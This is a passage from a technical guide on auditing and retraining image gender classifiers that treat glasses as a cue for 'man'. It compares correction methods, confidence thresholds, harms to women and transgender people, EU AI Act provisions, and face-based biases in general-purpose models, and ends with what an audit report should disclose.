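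The reductions of up to "more than 50 times" reported in the article's abstract come from skin-lesion photographs. Adding a black frame to these photographs flipped 5,014 of ViT's predictions before augmentation and 87 after. ViT relied on black frames far more than any of the networks relied on glasses, so there was more dependence to remove. Augmentation also reduced accuracy more on lesions than it did on faces. EfficientNet's F1 score on unaltered lesion photographs fell from 86.6 to 73.0 when the team added a frame to every training image.

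The main weakness in the glasses evidence is that both training and testing used flat images of glasses pasted onto photographs. A network that learned to tell pasted glasses from real ones could ignore the pasted ones and still treat real ones as evidence for "man". The flip rate would then fall without any benefit to women who wear glasses. Engineers whose data has labels for glasses can reduce this risk by also reweighting the photographs of real wearers.

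Pasting glasses on women alone would replace one shortcut with another if the network could recognise pasted frames, because it would learn that they indicate a woman. This method might need fewer edited images, though, since adding glasses to about 10% of the women without them would bring the Gdańsk class ratio to 1.

### How the other methods compare

Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods, but they did not test them on glasses or include targeted data augmentation. Two of their experiments used CelebA faces. In one, the network had to recognise smiling, and the spurious cue was a watermark in the corner of the picture. In the other, it had to recognise blond hair, and the cue was gender.

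They made the task deliberately hard. Each network had 800 training photographs and started from random weights. In the versions most like the glasses problem, half of the unsmiling people had a bold watermark but only 2% of the smiling people did, and half of the people with other hair colours were men but only 2% of the blond people were. The rare group therefore had just eight training photographs. These are the worst-group accuracies:

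| Method | What it needs | Smiling, with watermark cue | Blond hair, with gender cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Nothing | 1.0% | 40.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | Cue labels for a small balanced set | 1.5% | 41.8% |
| Group DRO | Cue labels for all training and validation photographs | 42.7% | 43.0% |
| P-ClArC | Cue labels for some photographs | 14.3% | 55.8% |
| RR-ClArC | Cue labels for some photographs | 65.4% | 66.1% |
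| CFKD | An image generator and a judge | 84.4% | 67.9% |

Every method except CFKD used correct cue labels in these tests. All five used validation photographs to decide when to stop or which settings to keep.

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine experiments, which also covered artificial squares and two kinds of microscope image. But it isn't reliable enough to use without checking. In one experiment with tissue samples from two hospitals, its average group accuracy didn't improve and its worst-group accuracy fell from 42% to 36%. The researchers inspected the generated pictures but couldn't find the reason.

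CFKD also requires more than the table shows. The judge in these experiments was a second network, trained on balanced data for the same task. An auditor who had such a network could use it in place of the faulty one. Without one, a person would have to judge four edited pictures for each photograph, or 4,000 for a set of 1,000. For a gender classifier, that person would also be deciding people's gender from their appearance. Bender is one of CFKD's developers, which is another reason to want a comparison by a separate team.

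Last-layer retraining probably did badly because the researchers refitted the last layer on photographs that the network had already seen, which they did to give every method the same data. The network had usually memorised these photographs, so there was almost no error left to learn from. Last-layer retraining did much better on images of ovarian follicles, where the smallest group had 93 training examples. It raised the worst-group accuracy from 48% to 71%, more than any other method. A team that set aside 167 women with glasses before training would be in a better position than the researchers were in either experiment.

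In most of the experiments, the researchers had only two validation photographs from each rare group, so a setting could look good by luck. A glasses project could easily have the same problem, because a random validation set of 200 photographs with the Gdańsk proportions would contain only one or two women with glasses. Engineers should add more photographs of women with glasses, and none of these women should appear in the final test.

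*Leveraging Text Guidance for Enhancing Demographic Fairness in Gender Classification* (Krishnan, 2025) trains the classifier with captions built from CelebA's labels, including "Eyeglasses". One version narrowed the accuracy gap between men and women on CelebA from 1.8 to 0.6 percentage points. The results compare genders and racial groups, so they don't show whether the captions made the classifier less dependent on glasses.

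### How fixing one shortcut can strengthen another

A network that stops using one cue may rely more on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues demonstrated this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), using composite pictures of cars. The network had to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture also had a city or country background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each matched the type of car in 95% of the training pictures.

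They then measured how many percentage points of accuracy the network lost when one or both of these cues pointed the wrong way:

| Training method | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO with background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO with object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO with both sets of labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

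Correcting for the background more than doubled the damage from a misleading object, and correcting for the object doubled the damage from a misleading background. Using both sets of labels reduced the damage from both cues, but accuracy on pictures like the training set fell from 97.6% to 91.6%. Keeping equal numbers of pictures from all eight groups lowered that accuracy to 71.1%, because the rarest groups were so small that the method had to discard most of the data.

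Gradient starvation, discussed earlier, suggests how this could happen with glasses. Once retraining removes the glasses cue, the network's errors on men in glasses grow, so their photographs do more to increase its reliance on every other feature that could mark them as men. Those features include reasonable evidence, such as the jaw, and spurious cues, such as short hair or the absence of lipstick.

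Pasted glasses could add to this by hiding eye makeup in many of the training images. Serianni and colleagues found that gender classifiers trained only on people with glasses focused on the mouth. Lipstick is strongly associated with the label "woman" in CelebA, so a classifier trained on images with less visible eye makeup might rely more on lipstick. Women without lipstick would then be at greater risk of being misclassified, including some of the women in glasses whom the retraining was meant to help.

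The effect may be small for glasses. In the car experiment, both cues appeared in every picture, while only 6% of the Gdańsk faces have glasses, so most photographs did not encourage the network to rely on frames. Li and colleagues also ran a test that more closely resembles pasting glasses on faces. They added watermarks at random to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of pictures of objects and animals, and retrained the last layer of a network on them. The accuracy lost to a watermark fell from 25 points to 6, and the measure of reliance on backgrounds barely changed, from 5.2 to 5.3. Altering textures had the worse side effect of making the network rely more on watermarks. Because many training pictures of cardboard boxes had a watermark, adding one raised the network's accuracy on boxes by 30 points before the texture change and by 36 points after it.

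Methods that infer the neglected groups may correct the wrong cue. In the car experiment, the network learned the background first and the object later. Just Train Twice reduced reliance on the background when its first round lasted one pass through the data, and on the object when it lasted two, but each time it increased reliance on the other cue. Hair and lipstick are much more common cues than glasses in face collections, so such a method would probably detect them first.

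Li and colleagues proposed Last Layer Ensemble, a method for handling several known cues. It trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered image, plus one for unaltered images. Another small classifier estimates which alteration a new picture most resembles and gives the matching layer more weight. With this method, a misleading background lowered accuracy on the car pictures by 2.1 points, a misleading object by 2.7, and both together by 5.9. A face version could have separate layers for added glasses, altered hair and altered makeup. Engineers would first need realistic edits that change only one of these, and makeup has proved especially difficult to change on its own.

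### Whether engineers can remove every cue

Even a longer list of cues would be incomplete. Meister, Zhao and colleagues, in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2023), looked for signs of gender in COCO and OpenImages, two large collections of everyday scenes. They trained classifiers on pictures from which they had removed more and more information, and measured performance by AUC, where 0.5 is chance:

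| What the classifier could see | AUC on COCO |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 0.93 |
| The person's silhouette, with no background | 0.75 |
| The background, with a rectangle covering the person | 0.71 |
| The average red, green and blue of the whole picture | 0.58 |

Even three numbers describing a picture's average colour were enough to predict gender better than chance. The researchers think this is partly because many of the men were on grassy sports fields. They also examined a method meant to erase evidence of gender from pictures, and found that 77% of the pixels it removed came from the background. They concluded that removing all such cues is largely infeasible, and advised developers to account for group differences explicitly and report results for each group.

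This is a good argument against claiming that a retrained classifier is free of spurious cues, but work on glasses is still worthwhile. Meister and colleagues considered attempts to keep gender information out of models that do other jobs, such as recognising objects. A gender classifier needs some evidence of gender, so the aim here is only to make it ignore glasses. Cropping images to the face also removes backgrounds such as sports fields, though differences in lighting, makeup and picture quality remain.

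Glasses deserve attention because the resulting errors concentrate on women who wear them. They are not a strong cue overall. On the Gdańsk photographs, a rule based only on glasses would have an AUC of about 0.55, lower than the AUC that average colour achieved on COCO. A cue with a slightly higher AUC might do less harm if its errors fell more evenly.

### Testing the retrained classifier

The retest should begin with frames that were not in the training set, including rimless, thick and dark pairs. Adding them by a different method, such as three-dimensional rendering, would make the test harder than pasting them on as before. Engineers should report how often the predicted gender flips in each direction and how much the score changes, and include the plain-bar control for occlusion.

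They should then test the new classifier on real glasses, ideally using photographs of the same people with and without them. The old and new classifiers can label the same pictures, so another McNemar's test can compare their errors. Suppose the old classifier mislabels 30 of 200 women in glasses, each photographed once. The new one corrects 20 of those errors but makes 6 new ones, leaving 16. The statistic is $(20-6)^2/26 \approx 7.5$, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

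The results should cover all four groups (men and women, with and without glasses), because a successful correction can make the classifier less accurate on one of them. The shortcut helps the classifier label men with glasses correctly, so their error rate would probably rise once it stopped using glasses. Overall accuracy on a collection full of men in glasses could therefore fall slightly even though the retraining had worked.

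To check for a Whac-A-Mole effect, engineers should also compare the old and new classifiers on women with short hair and women without makeup, both with and without glasses. Repeating the training with different random starting points would show how much the results vary by chance.

If pasting glasses onto faces flips fewer predictions after training, but errors on real women in glasses do not fall, the network may have learned to distinguish pasted frames from real ones. The original errors may also have had another cause, such as missing makeup.

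## Deciding whether the classifier should be used

An audit can measure how often a classifier mislabels women in glasses, and retraining can lower that rate, but neither settles whether anyone should use the classifier. An error rate that hardly matters when counting the women on magazine covers could be unacceptable when controlling who can unlock a door. The owner has to decide separately for each use, and can always do without the gender label.

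### Counting men and women in a collection

Automatic labels can save time for researchers who study how often women appear in the media. *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems* (Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues, 2020) cites a comparison in which a commercial service labelled 1,818 images in under five minutes, while a person took nearly 35 hours. A wrong label in such a count has no direct effect on the person pictured, and if the classifier mislabels equal numbers of men and women, the errors cancel out in the total.

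The errors from a glasses shortcut don't cancel. If $q$ is the true share of women, and $e_W$ and $e_M$ are the error rates for women and men, the classifier will report a share of

$$\hat q = q(1-e_W) + (1-q)\,e_M$$

Take a collection that is exactly half women, and the classifier from the invented audit, which mislabelled 15.5% of women with glasses and 1.1% of men with glasses:

| Share wearing glasses | Error rate for women | Error rate for men | Reported share of women |
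|---|---|---|---|
| As in the Gdańsk photographs | 3.2% | 2.8% | 49.8% |
| Half the US survey rates | 7.1% | 2.5% | 47.7% |
| The US survey rates | 11.3% | 1.9% | 45.3% |

A researcher who compared film stills with staff photographs could report a gap of 4.5 points where none exists. More photographs would narrow the margin of error, to about one point either way with 10,000 of them, but wouldn't remove the false gap.

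Solving the equation for $q$ gives a correction:

$$q = \frac{\hat q - e_M}{1 - e_W - e_M}$$

This correction only works with error rates measured on the collection being counted. The error rates in the last row correct 45.3% to 50%, but those from the celebrity photographs give 45.2%, which is no improvement. The researcher therefore has to label a random sample of the new collection by hand. But a hand count of 1,000 photographs has a margin of error of only about three points, so for a single overall figure it would probably be more accurate than the classifier. Automatic labels are more useful for comparing many subgroups, though the error rates may differ between subgroups.

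Schwemmer and colleagues tested commercial services on portraits of members of the US Congress and on pictures the members had posted on Twitter. The services recognised women at substantially lower rates than men, and the researchers concluded that such classifiers are unsuitable for gender-related analyses. They didn't study glasses, but their result gives reason not to assume that errors will average out.

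### When the label affects one person

A badly targeted advert usually does the viewer little harm, and the advertiser may not need to know the viewer's gender. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker pointed out in *How Computers See Gender* (2019) that a cosmetics company would do better to look for makeup, since that would include everyone who wears it. Sorting customers by predicted gender would be an especially poor use on an optician's website, because nearly all its customers wear glasses.

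A classifier's errors can deny people access to a service. Suppose a service for women checks applicants' photographs with the invented classifier, and 10,000 women apply, with the same share wearing glasses as among women in the US survey. The service would turn away about 1,130 of them, and 1,029 of those would be wearing glasses. A woman rejected in glasses would probably be rejected again if she reapplied in the same pair.

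Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025), in *Fairness Through Feedback*, argue that nobody should use a gender classifier to decide who gets a service or an advantage. They discuss Giggle, a women-only online platform that the Australian trans woman Roxanne Tickle sued in 2022. According to the reports they cite, Giggle's software had accepted her as a woman, but a person who later reviewed her picture blocked her. So a manual check doesn't necessarily protect people from a wrong decision.

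### Whether any visible cue is the right one

Calling glasses a spurious cue implies that some other cue is a proper one. Quaresmini and Zanotti reject this implication for gender. They distinguish sex, which is largely biological, from gender, which they treat as how people identify themselves, and from gender expression, which is how people present themselves to others. A photograph shows some gender expression and some traces of sex. On this view, a classifier that switches from glasses to lipstick has only replaced one convention with another.

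If the label is supposed to record identity, the objection is right, and retraining cannot resolve it. But some users want to know how a person would look to a stranger. Someone studying women's visibility on television may well want this, and then hair and makeup are legitimate evidence because strangers use them. In 2019 the company Clarifai called its output "gender appearance", with the values "masculine" and "feminine", which is closer to what software can measure.

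Glasses would still be a worse cue than hair for that purpose, because they are associated with men in the celebrity photographs but with women in the US survey. The validity objection limits what the label can be taken to mean, but some conventional cues still cause more errors than others.

Classifiers may also do better on people who look conventional in other ways. Doh and Karagianni (2024), in *My Kind of Woman*, used an image generator to make pictures of "attractive" and "unattractive" men and women. They found that gender classification accuracy varied with attractiveness across the 2,324 cropped faces.

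#### Errors on transgender and non-binary people

Scheuerman and colleagues measured what happens when the reference label comes from the person pictured. They collected 2,450 public Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven gender hashtags that people had put on their own posts, and ran them through four commercial services. These are the error rates:

| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
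|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 0.6% | 4.9% | 1.4% | 0% | 1.7% |
| #man | 4.6% | 1.7% | 2.6% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| #transwoman | 9.4% | 22.6% | 5.7% | 12.9% | 12.7% |
| #transman | 38.3% | 24.0% | 28.6% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The services were designed to return only two genders, so every answer for the people in the last row was wrong. A better set of training photographs would not have changed that.

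The hashtags are imperfect labels, since a trans man may just use #man, and the services have changed since 2019. The study also doesn't report separate results for people with glasses. A classifier that treated glasses as a sign of a man would probably make more errors on trans women who wear them and fewer on trans men who do. Removing this shortcut could then raise the error rate for trans men in glasses, who may already be misclassified often. Nobody has tested this, but an auditor with suitable volunteers should.

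### Letting people correct the label

Quaresmini and Zanotti propose that the person being classified should make the final decision. Their system shows its prediction and gives the user five seconds to type "man", "woman" or "non-binary". If the user types nothing, the prediction stands. In their published pseudocode, it also stands if the user types anything else, which would include "nonbinary" without the hyphen. They had built a prototype but not released it when they described it.

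They consider whether someone might lie, for example to use a parking space reserved for women. They answer that the label should never decide who gets such a benefit, so there would be little reason to lie.

For most uses, asking people their gender seems better than guessing it and letting them correct the label. A person who can correct a label can also supply one, and asking first avoids showing anyone a wrong guess. The five-second limit makes the problem worse, because a wrong label stays if the person doesn't notice it in time. Someone who took off her glasses for the photograph might need most of those five seconds to put them back on and read the prompt.

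Correction can't help with an archive, because the people in the pictures aren't there to respond. Where correction is practical, a log could show whether women in glasses correct the label far more often than other women. If they do, the owner has a reason to run the flip test. The log would still undercount errors, since not everyone who is mislabeled will reply.

### Whether a confidence threshold would catch the error

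Most classifiers return a confidence score with each label, and defenders say critics ignore it. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, made this argument in 2019 against an MIT Media Lab study of commercial gender classifiers. ITIF's *Note to Press* quotes Amazon's documentation from that time, which recommended a confidence threshold of at least 99% wherever a wrong label could harm the person pictured. It also cites a replication by IBM that found an error rate of 3.46%, compared with the 16.97% the researchers had reported.

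The complaint is partly fair, because an audit should test a product with the settings its maker recommends. But ITIF doesn't report how many faces get no label at a given threshold, and a classifier can achieve a low error rate by labelling only the easiest faces.

A 99% threshold could withhold the wrong labels caused by a modest glasses shortcut. If a classifier gives glasses exactly the weight that the Gdańsk photographs justify, adding glasses to a bare face multiplies the odds of "man" by about 8.6. For a woman whom the classifier labelled correctly without glasses, those odds started below 1 to 1, so with glasses they stay below about 8.6 to 1, a probability of about 90%. The threshold requires odds of 99 to 1, so it would withhold all the wrong labels that adding glasses caused.

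This assumes that the scores are accurate, but neural networks are often overconfident. If a network's raw scores were twice as large as they should be, the odds would be squared, and glasses could produce a wrong answer with up to 98.7% confidence. If the scores were three times as large, the limit would be 99.8%, and some errors would pass a 99% threshold. A network that relied on glasses more than the data justified could have the same problem. In Scheuerman and colleagues' test, Clarifai mislabelled a woman who had a ponytail and a leather jacket, with 95.1% confidence. That error would have passed a 95% threshold but not a 99% one.

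No published study has tested thresholds against a glasses shortcut. An auditor can run this test by adding glasses to women's photographs and counting how many the classifier labels "man" with a score above the threshold.

The threshold also removes labels from some groups more than others. With the Gdańsk weight, a woman in glasses gets a label only if the rest of her face favours "woman" by about 770 to 1, while a man in glasses needs only about 13 to 1 in favour of "man". Suppose a collection has 500 women and 500 men in glasses, and the threshold leaves labels for 60% of the women and 90% of the men, all of them correct. The error rate is zero, but women make up only 300 of the 750 labelled faces, or 40%. At an automated gate with no staff to let her in, a woman without a label would be no better off than one with a wrong label.

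Three of the eight services with a gender classifier that Scheuerman and colleagues examined returned no score, so users could not set a threshold. High scores also don't help non-binary people. Kairos, for example, returned scores for "male" and "female" that added up to 1, so a face that looked very unlike one category scored highly for the other.

### What companies offer and what EU law says

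Several large companies have withdrawn gender labels since that study. Google told developers in February 2020 that its image-labelling service would stop using "man" and "woman". IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial analysis software that June. Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would retire gender prediction from its Face service, along with predictions of age, hair and makeup. But Amazon, Face++ and Kairos all offered two-gender classification in the tests that Owens and colleagues published in 2024. An auditor should check both the current documentation and the output, because a company can change either at any time. Withdrawing a cloud service also doesn't affect open models, which anyone can download.

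The European Union's AI Act covers gender classification under "biometric categorisation", and recital 16 names sex as one possible category. Article 5 bans the use of biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Gender isn't on that list, so the Act doesn't ban gender classifiers as such.

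It is unclear whether gender classifiers count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, which would bring duties such as risk management and human oversight. Annex III of the Act includes biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes", and EU equality law treats sex as a protected attribute. But recital 54 explains the entry by referring to Article 9(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which lists neither sex nor gender. A company that plans to rely on either reading needs legal advice. A classifier's use can also make it high-risk, since Annex III has a separate entry for recruitment software.

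A July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Separately, Article 50 requires organisations that use biometric categorisation to tell the people exposed to it, with an exception for some police uses.

### General-purpose models

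People can now get a gender label for a photograph without a dedicated classifier, by asking a general-purpose model that accepts both images and text. *FaceLLM* (2025) evaluates such models on a benchmark that includes gender prediction.

*Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026) is not evidence for or against a glasses shortcut in gender classifiers. Dolan (2026) covered the study for the psychology news site PsyPost on 27 September, in *Popular AI models use arbitrary facial features to predict criminality and job performance*, reporting that chatbots judge character from people's faces. The study's main experiments used pairs of computer-generated faces that differed in shape and texture, in ways that earlier research had linked to looking competent or trustworthy. Glasses were not among the features that varied, and the models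 chose between people on character rather than labelling their gender.

It does show how strongly such models can respond to a face. These are the shares of trials in which each model chose the face that people tend to rate as more competent:

| Model | "Who is more competent?" | Decisions such as whom to hire |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 96% | 87% |
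| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 89% |

The three newer models were at least as biased as GPT-4o, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a more capable model needs less testing. All four have since been superseded. The prompts told the models to go with their instincts when unsure, which may have produced more answers than an ordinary question would. Lehr and colleagues note that the competent-looking faces also tend to look more masculine. A model could therefore favour men in a hiring decision without stating anyone's gender.

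Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) did vary glasses in *StylisticBias*. They generated 500 faces, changed one feature at a time, and had six open models choose between descriptions such as "competent" and "incompetent". Adding eyewear raised the share of favourable answers by about 3.5 percentage points on average, close to the effect of makeup (3.7). General-purpose models evidently respond to glasses, but the study didn't test whether they treat glasses as a sign that the wearer is a man.

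An average can hide opposite effects for different groups. Long hair, for example, lowered the share of favourable answers by 2.1 points for men and raised it by 0.6 points for women.

The flip test needs little change for these models. The auditor asks the model whether the person in a picture is a man or a woman, adds glasses to the picture, and asks again. Because the answer can depend on the wording, Kolli and colleagues asked each question 12 times per picture, using four arrangements of the options and three random seeds. The auditor should also count refusals in each group, since a model that more often declined to label women in glasses would distort a count, as a threshold does. If the model is used to rank job applicants, the auditor should test the ranking too, because glasses could change it even if the gender label stayed the same. Lehr and colleagues suggest keeping photographs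 of faces out of high-stakes decisions altogether.

### What an audit report should disclose

A reader should be able to work out from the report whether its results apply to their own use. It should include:

- What the gender label is meant to record, who assigned it in the test photographs, and what the classifier does with people who are neither men nor women. Scheuerman and colleagues recommend using labels that people chose for themselves.
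- The uses the audit covers, and any it rules out.
- The exact version, settings and test date. ITIF complained that the MIT researchers had tested Amazon's software in August 2018, and that Amazon had updated it by the time they published.
- Where the photographs came from, how many different people they show, and how common glasses are among the men and women in them, compared with the place where the classifier will operate.
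- The number of photographs and errors for men and women with and without glasses, with confidence intervals.
- The flip rate in each direction, the changes in score, the kinds of frames used, and the results of the controls for covered eyes.
- Any confidence threshold, and the share of each group that it leaves without a label.
- For a retrained classifier, the results before and after on real glasses, and on women with short hair or no makeup.
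- For a general-purpose model, the full prompt, the number of repetitions and the refusals.
- How someone can challenge a wrong label, and how long that takes.

The report should then give a verdict on each use and compare that use with the best alternative. An auditor might approve the invented classifier for a rough count of a large archive, provided the researchers hand-label a sample and use it to correct the total. The auditor should reject it for a women-only service, where it would turn away about one woman in nine.
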